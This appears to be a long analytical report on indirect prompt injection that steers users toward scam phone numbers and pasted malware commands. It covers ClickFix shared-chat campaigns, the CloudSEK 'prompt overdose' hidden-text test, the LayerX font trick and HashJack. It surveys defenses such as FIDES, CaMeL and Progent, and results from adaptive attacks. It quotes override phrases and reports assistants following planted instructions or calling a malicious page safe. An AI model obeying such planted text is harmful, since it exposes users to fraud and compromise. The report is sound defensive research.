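The attackers created these conversations themselves. ChatGPT lets users publish a copy of a chat on its official site. Kaspersky found that the attackers used carefully written prompts to get the guide they wanted, then removed the earlier dialogue that would have looked suspicious. Victims read the guide on a public web page, where a line above the chat identified it as a copy of a conversation with an anonymous user. The attackers did not inject anything into the victims' own assistants.

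Kaspersky and Huntress saw attackers bring people to the page in different ways. Kaspersky describes paid Google advertisements for people searching for "chatgpt atlas", which led to a false installation guide for OpenAI's Atlas browser. Huntress describes highly ranked search results, which it attributes to manipulation of the rankings, and its researchers reproduced them with several similar questions about Mac storage. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Abuse Google Ads and Claude.ai Chat Feature to Trick macOS Users* describes a later campaign that used Google advertisements and shared chats on Anthropic's Claude.ai that posed as advice from Apple Support. Huntress does not count its own case as ClickFix because there was no fake test to prove that the visitor was human. Kaspersky considers the method a variant of ClickFix, which makes more sense because the victim still copies and runs a command to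 solve a supposed problem.

The product demonstrations left open whether anyone would obey the false text. The Huntress case shows that at least one person will run a command because it appears in an assistant's format on an assistant's website. These infections do not show that injection is common. Nor do they show what share of visitors ran the command, because nobody outside the criminal group knows how many people opened the page and left. People might also respond differently to their own assistant, either by trusting it more or by asking it a further question. When Kaspersky asked ChatGPT whether it was safe to follow the malicious instructions, ChatGPT answered that it was not.

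### CloudSEK's summarizer test

In 2025 the security company CloudSEK tested whether hidden text on a page could make a summarizer give its user ClickFix steps. The test page's visible text was harmless material about nerve signals and the immune system. Its hidden text included dozens of copies of instructions to paste a command into the Windows Run box. A separate hidden passage, also repeated, contained orders to ignore everything else and output those steps word for word.

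CloudSEK calls the repetition "prompt overdose" and explains it as a way of dominating the limited amount of text that a model considers at once. If the visible text has v words, the steps have h words and the page contains k copies of them, the hidden steps make up this share of the input:

kh / (v + kh)

If the visible text is 300 words long and the steps are 40, one copy of the steps makes up about 12% of the input and 50 copies make up about 87%. With 50 copies, a summarizer that ignored the order to output only the steps might still write mostly about them, because they would be most of its input. CloudSEK describes only tests that combined the repetition with the order, so its results do not show how much each contributed.

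CloudSEK names two tools it tried: Sider.ai, a commercial assistant, and a browser extension it built itself. Most of the summaries contained only the attacker's steps. Occasionally the summarizer added a short version of the visible text, which diluted the instructions but did not remove them. CloudSEK reports no clearer failure of the attack than these mixed summaries, and it gives neither the number of runs nor a success rate. The command was harmless.

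CloudSEK concludes that any summarizer that processes raw HTML without cleaning it is vulnerable, but it names only two tools, one of them homemade, which is too few to support that. It also guesses that better wording could bring the success rate close to 100%. A later laboratory test, Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, supports the narrower claim that an unprotected summarizer is easy to hijack. It used hidden HTML against an email summarizer with no guards and set the criteria for success in advance.

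### What injections on the live web ask for

Laboratory tests cannot show how many people have planted such text. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for it in 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl of the public web. They searched for 3,963 typical phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two indexes of internet-connected computers brought the total to 15,387.

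Most of these had little to do with defrauding users. The researchers sorted the injections by aim, and one injection could have several.

| Aim | Injections | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a given phrase in the response |
| Overriding instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
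| Improving a reputation | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Stealing data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

The classification has no category for false support numbers or for commands meant for the user to run. In the disruption group, 157 injections contained commands, such as an order to delete files, but these were meant for the AI system to execute. The clearest attempt to act through the user was a template that told the assistant to send its user to a different website. It appeared 1,262 times, all on one host.

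Two other surveys found a similar mixture. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that 28.6% of the injections in its data were meant to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% to destroy data. None of the 12 cases it detailed involves a planted support number or a command for the user to paste, though one injection recommends a fake betting site as the only one to trust. Google scanned several versions of the same public crawl and found pranks, search promotion, attempts to keep AI systems away, and a few crude attempts at theft and destruction. It counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, and noted that the crawl leaves out most social media.

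These surveys are weak evidence of how common fraudulent phone numbers are. A page can list a false airline support line without any phrase like "ignore previous instructions", so the Khodayari search would miss it, and Google began with similar phrases. The surveys also cover web pages, not private email, which carried the injected text in the Gemini and Copilot demonstrations. Low counts of injected support numbers are therefore consistent with the large campaigns that Aurascape and Globes describe. Scammers may have little reason to write injections when an ordinary false page works.

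Injections copied from the live web also work less often than those researchers design. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they had found by asking 13 models to summarize pages containing them. When the models received plain text, they followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs, and the smallest models did so in 8%. When they received the HTML, which contains clues that a passage is hidden, the overall rate was 1.1%. Gibney's result came from a payload written to defeat a particular unguarded summarizer, whereas many web injections are jokes or protests whose writers probably never tested them.

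*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani, describes further examples that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Sewani argues that the impact grows with the AI's privileges and that a browser assistant that can only summarize is "low-risk". That ranking is sensible for injections that try to make an agent pay someone or delete a database, but it underestimates the risk from replies. Rivlin lost money even though the AI Overview that gave him the phone number had no power to charge a card.

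### Evidence, speed and reversal

The two kinds of instruction create different problems for the person who has to deal with the harm afterwards.

| | Telephone call | Pasted command |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Call log and card statement, often no recording | Hidden files, malware that restarts itself, traffic to the attacker's server |
| Speed | Minutes to a day, after a conversation | Starts when the user presses Enter, with full control once the user types the password |
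| Reversal | Card issuer may block or refund the charge | Owner can clean the computer and change passwords but cannot recover copied data |

A command leaves much better evidence than a phone call. Huntress started with an alert from the infected Mac and could trace the infection back to the search and the shared page, which anyone could open. After a fraudulent call, the victim has a number and a charge, and the investigator has to rely on the victim's memory for the rest. In either case, the evidence doesn't necessarily lead to an assistant, because the only record of a false reply might be in the assistant's history.

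A phone call is slower than a pasted command and also takes up the scammer's time. The victim can become suspicious and hang up, and a bank or card issuer still has to process the payment. American Express had already flagged the $4,500 charge when Hannon reported it, even though she had signed for it. Couch-Friedman warns that banks and card companies are refunding victims less often than they used to. With a pasted command, the user has one natural moment for doubt, when the script prompts for a password, and someone who thinks they are freeing disk space has a plausible reason to enter it.

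Recovery depends more on what the attacker takes than on how they take it. Maya's employer can restore her access within minutes of learning about the call, but the attacker will still know whatever they read in her mail before then. The worst case in these reports is the fake wallet application, because anyone with the recovery phrase can move the owner's cryptocurrency, and no card issuer can reverse the transfer.

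## What defenses that guard tool calls guarantee about the reply

Since 2023, researchers have designed assistants whose tools stay under control even when planted text takes over a model inside them. These designs restrict what an outsider's text can influence, without having to recognize malicious text, and some come with mathematical proofs. Most of them still let the outsider's words reach the user. Microsoft's FIDES labels such a reply as untrusted, so a developer could hold it back. But an assistant that held back every reply with that label could not summarize incoming mail.

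### A privileged model and a quarantined one

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the assistant between two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but it never processes text from outsiders. The quarantined model processes that text and has no tools, and the designer assumes an attacker may control it at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. It stores each piece of outside text under a name such as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name.

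Willison's example is a request to summarize the latest email. The controller fetches the email and stores it as VAR1. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1, the quarantined model writes one, and the controller stores the result as VAR2. The privileged model then sends an instruction to display "Your latest email, summarized:" followed by VAR2, and the controller replaces VAR2 with the summary.

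If Maya's employer used this design, planted text that ordered a password reset would fail, because the quarantined model has no reset tool and the privileged model never receives the order. The design would not stop planted text that asked for a false warning and a phone number. With every component working as Willison intended, the quarantined model would write the warning into the summary and the controller would display it.

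Willison describes this problem in a section headed "You're still vulnerable to social engineering". In his example, a reply gives the user a block of encoded private data and tells them to paste it into a website to get a funny picture. His design blocks links and images that lead to unapproved sites, but that doesn't help when the user copies the data by hand. He suggests that a language model could warn users about possible copy-and-paste attacks. He is generally skeptical of such filters, but thinks this one might be useful because a false alarm does little harm when the only result is a warning.

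Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) are less cautious in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. They describe an email summarizer built on Willison's design and say its output can be "safely read by the user". The summary can't start a tool call, so it is safe as far as the assistant's tools are concerned, but it isn't safe for Maya, who might follow an attacker's instructions in it. The paper excludes attacks that mislead a model with false information. That is a reasonable limit for work on controlling agents, but it means "safely" promises less than most readers would assume.

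### Fixed plans and tool policies

Another approach has the model commit to a plan before it processes anything from outside. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for web browsing in which the agent finishes writing a program from approved functions for each website before running it. Planted text cannot add a step to the finished program. However, if the last step is to show the user a summary, the plan ensures only that a summary will appear, and the outsider's page still affects what the summary says.

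Tool policies are the gateway rules described earlier, applied to each call's tool and inputs. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, Progent, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They used a small open model on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted instructions, but left out the travel tasks. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack, from 45.2% to 27.1%.

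According to the same paper, controlling actions "does nothing about injections whose payload is text", such as a misleading summary or an injected instruction to the user. Narisetty and colleagues report that such attacks are an explicit non-goal of CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that tracks where each value came from and checks it at the tool call. They expect the gap to grow as people act on more text written by agents.

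### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, attaches labels to data and carries them over to everything derived from it. For integrity, the basic labels are T (trusted) and U (untrusted). When the system combines data, the result takes the less trusted label:

T + T → T

T + U → U

U + U → U

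If a model processes Maya's request (T) together with an outsider's email (U), its output is labeled U, because the system cannot reliably determine which input influenced which words. Before a consequential tool call, such as a bank transfer, the software checks the label and blocks the call if the label is U. To keep one email from making the whole conversation untrusted, FIDES puts the email's text in a variable hidden from the planning model, much as Willison's controller does.

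In the formal description of FIDES, the policy check comes immediately before each tool call, but the step that ends the conversation returns the reply with its label and no check. Costa and colleagues explain that they consider responses to the user "inconsequential", and add that where this is inappropriate, a developer can check every action the planner chooses, including the final reply. Extending FIDES to Maya's false warning would therefore be technically easy, but it would be hard to write a rule for replies that doesn't also block honest summaries.

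In one AgentDojo attack, planted text gets the assistant to tell the user that a particular place is "incredibly gorgeous and worth a visit". No tool is involved, so no policy applies. "We do not protect against such attacks," Costa and colleagues write, and they exclude them from their count of real injections. They also exclude blocked calls that AgentDojo had scored as successes and actions that their policies allow. Their finding that FIDES with policy checks stopped every attack therefore covers only attacks on tools and confidential data. They point out that the praise still carries its U label, so the assistant's screen could display the label or its software could block the praise, although blocking could make the assistant much less useful.

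Microsoft has since put the approach into products. Its post *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. A second Microsoft post, *Information-flow control*, describes experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, where the check also comes before each tool call. The second post mentions one way to restrict the content of a reply. A developer can model a link to an unapproved site as a public channel, so that the rules on confidential data apply to it. This would help against the leak of Teams messages that Permiso demonstrated, but not against a phone number in plain text.

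### Why the strict rule forbids a summary

A developer who wanted a real guarantee about replies could adopt the strictest rule available: no text influenced by untrusted content may reach the user. Let R(q, d) be the reply to request q when the outside content is d. The rule requires

R(q, d) = R(q, d′)

for every request q and every pair of outside contents d and d′. Security researchers call this property noninterference. Language models choose words partly at random, so a version for AI agents has to compare probabilities instead of single outputs. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, define such a version and prove that it holds for every program in a small language they designed for building agents. A computer has checked the proof.

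Suppose q is "summarize this email". In d, a supplier moves a meeting to Tuesday, and in d′, the supplier cancels an order. The strict rule requires Maya to get the same reply in both cases, so the reply cannot tell her which email arrived. Any useful summary of an outsider's email therefore breaks the rule, even if it is accurate. Taken literally, the rule also forbids "you have one new message", because outsiders decide how many messages to send.

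The task categories in the FIDES study give a rough idea of how many tasks the strict rule would forbid. Costa and colleagues classed 47.5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 90% of its travel tasks as ones where the planner can set its steps in advance but needs a second model to process text it cannot see. The share forbidden may differ because some of these tasks send the result to a tool instead of the user.

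*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a weaker condition, under which the agent's decision may depend on the task-relevant content of outside data but must not change because of anything irrelevant that an attacker adds. This is much closer to what people want from a summary, since it allows the summary to depend on the meeting date but not on a hidden order to the summarizer. But a trust label records where text came from, not whether it is relevant. If an email openly claims that Maya's password expires today, that claim belongs in a summary of the email. To distinguish that claim from an injected warning, software must judge meaning, which probably requires another fallible language model.

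### Endorsement and restricted output types

Practical systems make exceptions to the strict rule through endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat some data derived from untrusted content as safe for a stated use. In the language that Garby and colleagues designed, a programmer endorses data with an explicit command, so a reviewer can find every exception. They also prove that endorsing a value's integrity does not weaken the protection of secrets.

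The usual way to justify an endorsement is to restrict the form of the data. The quarantined model may answer only with a yes or no, a choice from a menu, a number or a date, and software rejects anything else. In 2023, Willison exempted fixed categories from his ban on passing the quarantined model's output to the privileged one. FIDES includes the output type in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted text.

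In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to check the reviews of a Paris hotel and reserve a room if its rating is above 4. The quarantined model processes the ratings and reviews and answers "true". The planner receives only that answer and makes the reservation. Someone who controlled the reviews might change the answer and win a booking, but could not use the answer to make the assistant send money or delete a file. The assistant also gives the user a summary of the reviews, which is free text with an untrusted label and could easily contain a false warning with a phone number.

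An endorsement that is safe for a model may be unsafe for a person. Jacob and colleagues allow any integer to pass from the quarantined model to the privileged one, because an integer cannot express a command. This rule is sound for a model choosing its next tool, but if the assistant prints a ten-digit integer after the words "Support number:", a person can dial it. The shopping agent in the same paper avoids the problem by limiting review scores to between 0 and 10, but the general rule sets no upper limit on integers.

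### How much information a phone number needs

An attacker can pass at most log₂ N bits of information through an output that can take N different values.

| Output | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight categories | 8 | 3 bits |
| Whole-number score from 0 to 10 | 11 | About 3.5 bits |
| Any ten-digit phone number | 10¹⁰ | About 33.2 bits |
| 100 words from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 10⁴⁰⁰ | About 1,329 bits |

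The last figure is an upper limit, since most sequences of 100 words make no sense. Even if grammar and meaning removed nine-tenths of the capacity, the remaining 133 bits would be enough to encode four phone numbers.

One choice among eight categories carries only three bits, so an attacker who controls it cannot deliver an arbitrary phone number. Twelve such choices would carry 36 bits, which is enough, but only if the trusted part of the system requested all twelve and something converted the answers back into digits. Jacob and colleagues guard against this kind of decoding by limiting the length of any list that the quarantined model returns.

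Capacity is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure harm. A menu of 1,000 verified support numbers carries about 10 bits, more than the eight categories, yet it is much safer than a free number field because the attacker's number isn't on it. Even a single bit can cause trouble if it answers the question "Is this account at risk?", because an attacker could use it to raise a false alarm. The developer would still write the alarm's wording, though, and could send Maya to her employer's real help desk. For telephone and command attacks, the most important factor is whether the output can contain the attacker's number or command.

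### What the restrictions cost

Nikolić and colleagues' system is the best evidence that restricted types can leave an agent useful. It hides the parts of a web page that outsiders wrote and lets the agent ask typed questions about them. On ten test websites, agents completed about as many tasks with the defense as without it, including tasks that depended on the hidden text. The defense raised the cost to between 1.05 and 1.84 times what it was without it. In a separate test, none of the attacks succeeded.

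Many of those tasks had short answers, such as the amount a user had sent someone. In tests on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the typed answers were not quite enough. Completion fully recovered once the quarantined model could also return free text, which the user had to approve first. For replies, that exception removes much of the protection, because the attacker is trying to persuade the same user who approves the text. Narisetty and colleagues object to asking users to endorse actions for similar reasons, since the attacker can target the user's judgment and people tire of repeated requests.

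Protecting tool calls alone already reduces the number of tasks an assistant completes. With OpenAI's o1 model, an unprotected planner in the FIDES study completed 82.0% of travel tasks and 96.2% of banking tasks, while FIDES with its policies on completed 68.0% and 56.2%. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Neither result includes any restriction on what the user may be told, which would make the assistant less useful still.

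For an email from an outsider, the possible rules for replies compare roughly as follows.

| Rule for the reply | What Maya can learn from the email | What happens to a planted phone number |
|---|---|---|
| No untrusted influence | Nothing | It cannot appear |
| One of eight categories | That it is, for example, an invoice | It cannot appear |
| Dates, amounts and scores within set limits | A meeting date or the amount due | It cannot appear unless a field has room for it |
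| Free text after Maya approves it | Everything in the summary | Maya has to spot it |
| Free text with an untrusted label | Everything in the summary | It appears, and the label helps only if the screen shows it |

The middle options are attractive for narrow jobs, such as sorting invoices. They are a poor substitute for a general summary, because people often ask for a summary when they don't know what an email contains and therefore can't choose the right fields in advance.

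### When the attacker makes a claim instead of giving an order

Many injection defenses assume that planted text contains an instruction. In November 2026, Amazon researchers published a benchmark built on a broader definition. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) counts planted content as an attack, whatever its wording, when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make.

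In one case from Zhang and colleagues, an agent has to resolve a dispute over a damaged item, and the user has told it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record lists an authorized refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence includes a claim for $1,074.99. The buyer could write this claim as an order to issue the larger refund, invent a policy that adds repair costs, or state that the authorized total is $1,074.99, which reads like ordinary data. They call all three attacks task tampering because the agent still performs the user's task but gets the result wrong.

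The benchmark has 90 cases in office work, software maintenance and marketplace disputes. In 52 of them the harm is in a structured field, such as an amount or an access level. In the other 38 it is in free-form content, such as the body of an email. The researchers ran five models with several defenses.

| Defense | Average attack success | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
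| Progent (tool policy) | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| DRIFT's isolator (removes suspected injections) | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| CaMeL (tracks sources) | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent made little difference because the attacks used tools that the task required. For example, an agent that must issue a refund needs permission to call the refund tool, and the attacker only changes the amount. In a closer analysis of two models, Progent blocked only 8 of the agents' 116 harmful calls. DRIFT's isolator did better. It cut the success rate of attacks on the agent's objective to 2.4%, but false claims about the current state of affairs still succeeded 12.1% of the time. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also stopped most of the legitimate work.

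The free-form cases are the closest to a reply. Zhang and colleagues observe that a plan or policy generally doesn't constrain what an agent writes in a free-text field. A rule can cap a refund, but it is hard to write one that allows only truthful notes. A reply to the user is all free text, so it has the same problem, and a tool policy does not cover it. A defense like Progent would therefore probably do no better against a false warning in a reply. The 15.4% figure does not measure this directly, because it combines structured and free-form cases and the automatic scoring examines tool calls. The benchmark also involved no human readers, so it can show that false content reached an email or a note, but not that anyone believed it or acted on it.

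Whether a source has authority over a claim is still a better test for replies than whether the text is worded like an instruction. The sender of an email has authority over what the sender wants, but not over when Maya's password expires. A summary that states the sender's claim about her password as fact therefore fails the test, but would pass if it attributed the claim to the sender. The same test might catch the false airline numbers that Aurascape found, because a stranger's Yelp review has no authority over an airline's telephone number. The test would be difficult to apply outside a benchmark. In the Amazon cases, the user's request either settles the decision or names the record that does. Maya only asks for a summary, so her assistant would have to work out who has authority over her password.

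### What injection tests count

A low attack rate on a standard injection test usually means that few attackers' tool calls went through. *INFUSE* (2026), one of the largest recent tests, ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models and measured how often they compromised the agent's behavior. Even an accurate rate of this kind may reveal little about replies. In the Progent study, attacks on the office tasks never succeeded, even with no defense. The researchers examined one of these runs and found that the model had processed a planted order to forward a security code, ignored it, and correctly answered the user's question about appointments. The planted text contained only orders to take actions, so the run does not show whether the model would have followed an order to add a false sentence to its answer.

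Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, published in August, bring the reply into the score. They give each run two values. The value s is 1 if the injected task succeeded, and a is 1 if the final reply reveals it. A success is covert when s = 1 and a = 0, and overt when both are 1. The ordinary attack success rate is then the sum of two parts:

attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

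A language model judged whether each reply revealed the attack, and the researchers compared its judgments with those of a second model and of people. In 2,087 successful attacks, whether the reply revealed the attack was related to what the agent did last. In about 71% of the runs that revealed it, the agent went straight from the injected task to the final reply, which tended to describe that task. In about 68% of the runs that did not reveal it, the agent returned to the user's task first, and the reply described the user's task instead. A reply that describes only the user's task is therefore weak evidence that the agent did nothing else.

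This measure still misses Maya's case. The assistant makes no tool call for the attacker, so s = 0 and the test records a failed attack. Counting the false warning as a success would not be enough to fix this. The judging model labels a run overt if the reply mentions something the injection introduced, such as the attacker's web address. A planted phone number would meet that condition, so the run would be classed as one where Maya had a chance to notice the attack, even though the number she would see is the one the attacker wants her to call.

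A few tests score the reply itself. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels* does so, but its planted instructions are for harmless changes to the wording. AgentDojo's travel recommendation is more like a real attempt to influence someone. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) comes closest to testing harmful advice. Its judging model compares the response an attacker wants with the normal response. To count, the attacker's version must differ from the normal one and have a concrete, non-trivial bad consequence. One category of harm covers false, manipulated or misleading information, and a fake password warning would probably qualify. However, the judge assesses how harmful the attacker's intended response is, not what a reader would do after seeing it.

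A test of Maya's case would also need to check whether each reply contains the planted phone number and whether it attributes the number to the email's sender. The first check is easy to automate because the tester chose the number. Together, the two checks would give a usable estimate of how often an assistant presents an attacker's number as its own advice, which is the share m in the earlier formula for the number of victims.

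## Cleaning the content before the model reads it

A developer can check outside content before the model receives it. If the check removes the planted text, that text can't affect the reply, whether the attacker wanted a tool call or a false warning. The check can therefore protect against telephone scams, which a tool gateway cannot do. Planted text is easy to recognize when the attacker has hidden it from the user, but much harder when it looks like the rest of the message.

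### Removing text that a person cannot see

The most dependable method gives the model only the words that a person would see. Software renders the message, which means working out how it would look on the recipient's screen, and deletes any text that meets one of these conditions:

- The font size is zero or too small to read.
- The letters match the background color.
- The text is completely or almost completely transparent.
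- The text lies outside the visible area of the page.

The planted passage in the Gemini email had white letters and a font size of zero, so it meets two of the conditions. The software would delete the whole passage, including the phone number, and Gemini would summarize the same message the recipient saw. The software ignores the passage's meaning, so rewording it would not prevent the deletion, and the attacker would have to make the text visible.

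Figueroa recommends that providers of AI models remove invisible text in this way. He also advises companies to "strip or neutralise" the styles that hide text in incoming mail. If a mail filter deletes only the styling, the model still receives the planted passage, but the recipient can see it too.

The conditions for removing hidden text need sensible limits. Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* describes a document in which a researcher, Bargury, hid a 300-word prompt in white letters at font size one. A rule that looked only for size zero would miss it. Deleting all white text would catch it but would also remove ordinary headings on dark backgrounds, so the software has to compare each text color with its background. An attacker can still use pale gray letters just above the size limit, which most people would overlook.

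### Planted text that stays visible

An attacker can also put the instruction in visible text that the user is unlikely to read. Suppose a supplier's long email to Maya ends with a legal notice whose last paragraph requires every summary to include an account warning and a support number. The software keeps the paragraph because it has the same text size and color as the rest of the email. Maya could find it by reading to the end, but she asked for a summary so that she wouldn't have to read the whole email.

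Rendering the page does not stop HashJack, because the page is genuine and the instruction is in the fragment, the part of the web address after the "#". The developer has to remove the fragment separately. Every other input that an outsider can write, such as a calendar title or a file name, needs its own check.

False claims in plain view, such as the fraudulent airline numbers that Aurascape found, are even harder to remove because they contain no instruction for a filter to find. Amazon's task-tampering tests confirmed that such a filter is weaker against them.

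### The LayerX font test

Hidden-text attacks give the model words that the user can't see. In December 2025, the browser security company LayerX tested the opposite case, using a web page that showed the user a dangerous command but gave the assistant harmless text.

The test page used a custom font. A font file determines which shape the browser draws for each character, and LayerX built one that assigned the wrong shapes to characters. The page's code contained readable fan fiction about a video game and a short block of apparent gibberish. The custom font displayed the fan fiction as gibberish and the gibberish as readable English. The page also shrank the fan fiction to one pixel and matched its color to the background, so a visitor saw only the decoded message in large green letters.

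The message promised a hidden surprise from the game if the visitor opened a terminal and typed a command. The command would open a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker control the computer remotely. LayerX then asked 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, whether the page was safe. All of them processed the page's code without rendering it, so they received the fan fiction and treated the encoded block as noise. None detected the threat, even with prompts LayerX designed to help them find it, and many encouraged the user to follow the steps.

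The assistants based their answers to the user's question on the wrong text; they were not obeying planted instructions. Their mistaken reassurance could persuade a cautious person who wanted a second opinion on a suspicious page to run the command.

Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) advises users to paste the exact command into the assistant instead of asking about the page. This is good advice for most ClickFix pages, but copying text from a page normally copies the underlying characters, not the shapes on the screen. On LayerX's page, the user would probably paste gibberish and would have to type out the visible command to get a useful answer.

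Most vendors rejected the report. Dia's policy covers prompt injection only when it automatically leaks data or takes unauthorized actions, which excludes actions the user carries out. Perplexity compared the attack to a person following bad advice on any website. That comparison leaves out the assistant, which the user in LayerX's scenario consulted because they were suspicious of the website. Google first gave the report high priority, then closed it in January 2026 because the attack relied too much on social engineering. LayerX says only Microsoft fully addressed the problem.

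### Why the two views must match

Let H be the words a person sees and G the words the software gives to the model. In the Gemini email, G contained a warning that was missing from H. On LayerX's page, H contained a command that was missing from G. A check that covers both attacks has to enforce

G = H

Deleting invisible text removes words from G but never adds any. On LayerX's page, it would delete the fan fiction, which is an improvement because the assistant would no longer have a harmless story to describe. But the assistant would still have only gibberish in place of the command.

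To recover the missing words, the software has to load the page's fonts, draw the page and read the text from the image. LayerX recommends comparing this text with the text in the code and raising the risk score when they differ. The comparison would also help with fonts that do the reverse, hiding instructions from the user while the model still receives them. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues studied such fonts in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*.

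Rendering doesn't always reproduce what the user sees. White text that is invisible on a light background may show up if the recipient's mail program uses a dark one, so the software has to know which display the person is using. A website can also send one page to the user's browser and another to the assistant's server, in which case even a perfect rendering shows the wrong page. An assistant that can't compare the two views should avoid calling a page safe, as LayerX advises.

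### Google's layers for Gemini

Once the views match, any remaining defense has to address the text's meaning. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) describes three such defenses for Gemini.

The first is an injection classifier, a separate model trained to detect malicious instructions in emails and files. If the classifier flags every item needed to answer a request, Gemini gives no answer. If it flags only some, Gemini leaves them out and answers from the rest. The user gets a notice when a defense is triggered.

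The second consists of reminders, placed around the outside text, to do the user's task and ignore any orders in that text. A related technique, spotlighting, uses special markers to separate the user's request from outside text. Figueroa suggests a similar reminder to ignore invisible text. The model may not follow these reminders.

Google also trains Gemini on examples that contain planted instructions, so it learns to continue with the user's task. Handwritten examples cover too few attacks for this training to work well, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), and a model may fail against new wording even in a familiar situation. Google DeepMind (2025) therefore built an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses.

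Google's other layers, which remove suspicious links, block outside images and ask for confirmation before risky actions, do little to block a phone number. The Gemini email attack became public four weeks after Google described these defenses, while Google was still introducing the classifiers. The demonstration therefore shows that Gemini was vulnerable then, but not how the finished system would perform.

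By April 2026, Google had a regular process for updating the defenses, which Gavish (2026) describes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. Staff collect new attacks from their own testers, outside researchers and public reports, then generate variations to retrain the classifiers. In urgent cases, they can add a simple text pattern without waiting for retraining. Such a pattern could quickly stop a bulk mailing that repeats one phone number, though the attacker could change the number. Google tests Gmail and Docs with each defense on and off, but Gavish gives no success rates, so outsiders cannot judge how much the process has helped.

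A classifier also has to avoid blocking legitimate content. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight web pages per million. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless pages would flag about seven real injections and 1,000 harmless pages in every million. The developer could make it less sensitive, but then more attacks would get through. Email is especially difficult, because a genuine message from Maya's help desk may also mention an expiring password and give a number to call.

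### Success rates against attackers who adapt

A defense that stops a fixed list of attacks may fail against someone who studies it and keeps trying. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against such attackers. In one method, a language model wrote possible injections, software tried them on the defended system, and the model then revised the most promising ones. More than 500 people also competed to break the defenses by hand.

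Spotlighting had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the set of simulated office and banking tasks, but the search method raised that to more than 95%. Repeating the user's request after the outside text was just as ineffective. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a credential check that the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. A model focused on the user's request may still follow an instruction that seems necessary to fulfill it. *INFUSE* found similar behavior in GPT-5, which often carried out planted instructions as if they were prerequisites and still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

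Classifiers failed partly because successful injections looked ordinary. In one, the attacker claimed that a new company policy required staff to log each rescheduled meeting by deleting a tracking file. A classifier strict enough to flag that sentence would probably flag many real policies. The attacker had an unusual advantage, though, because the search method received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which make up much of what researchers have found on the live web.

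Training did no better in these tests. StruQ and SecAlign, two academic systems, reserve special markers for outside text, remove any copies of those markers that an attacker inserts, and train the model to ignore instructions between them. Handwritten attacks on both almost always failed. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) used full access to the models' internal workings to search for short strings that made the models focus on the planted instruction and ignore the rest of their input. Attackers don't normally have this access to a commercial assistant, so the results describe a worst case.

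Newer commercial models are much harder to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports tests with and without probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the hardest coding test, the automated attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios and made 200 attempts at each. The probes cut its success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Every success came through Opus 4.8, an older model that answers when a separate safeguard diverts a request, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

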